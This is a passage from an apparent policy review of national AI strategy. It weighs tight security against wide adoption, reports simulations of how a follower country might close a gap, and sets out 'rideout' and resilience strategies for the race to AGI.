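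Tight security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that isolating computers and closely monitoring staff could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating a project in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Restricting access also slows the spread of the best AI through the leader's own economy. Tight security may still be worthwhile if an intelligence explosion is close, but it could waste much of the lead's value if progress stays gradual.

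A government that expects wide use to matter more than a capability lead would train engineers, help firms reorganise and make good models cheap to use. It would also invest in chips, electricity and factories to run many systems and produce physical goods. Wide use spreads AI over more sites, which a rival would find harder to sabotage than one frontier project.

Some spending, such as on chips and power, suits both strategies. Participants in the Day After exercises often called for capital investment and looser energy rules. They also suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive government data, which might improve research and government use but would make theft more damaging.

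Sytsma's simulations support early action by a follower, though the best policy depends on why the gap is growing. He tested a policy package that restricts the leader's hardware and weakens its ability to learn from use, starting when the leader's income per person reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing quality, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. Limiting the leader's access to foreign markets and platforms prevented such a gap in only 15 percent and 0.6 percent of these cases, respectively.

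Few followers could carry out the stronger policy, because a country that is behind in chips can't easily cut off the leader. A follower could more easily expand its own use of AI or copy the leader's models. Sytsma suggests that governments track how fast countries deploy AI, how much income they put into hardware and how much their models improve through wide use, as well as who has the most capable system.

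Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose preparing for either outcome. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive being second for a while would have less reason to attack whoever was first.

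Resilience may also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that being modestly better at coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive advantage. Backup systems, spare capacity and trained staff are useful whether the danger comes from a rival or from a country's own AI. But a rideout strategy also requires defences that keep pace with rapidly changing weapons, and a country far behind the frontier might not build them in time.
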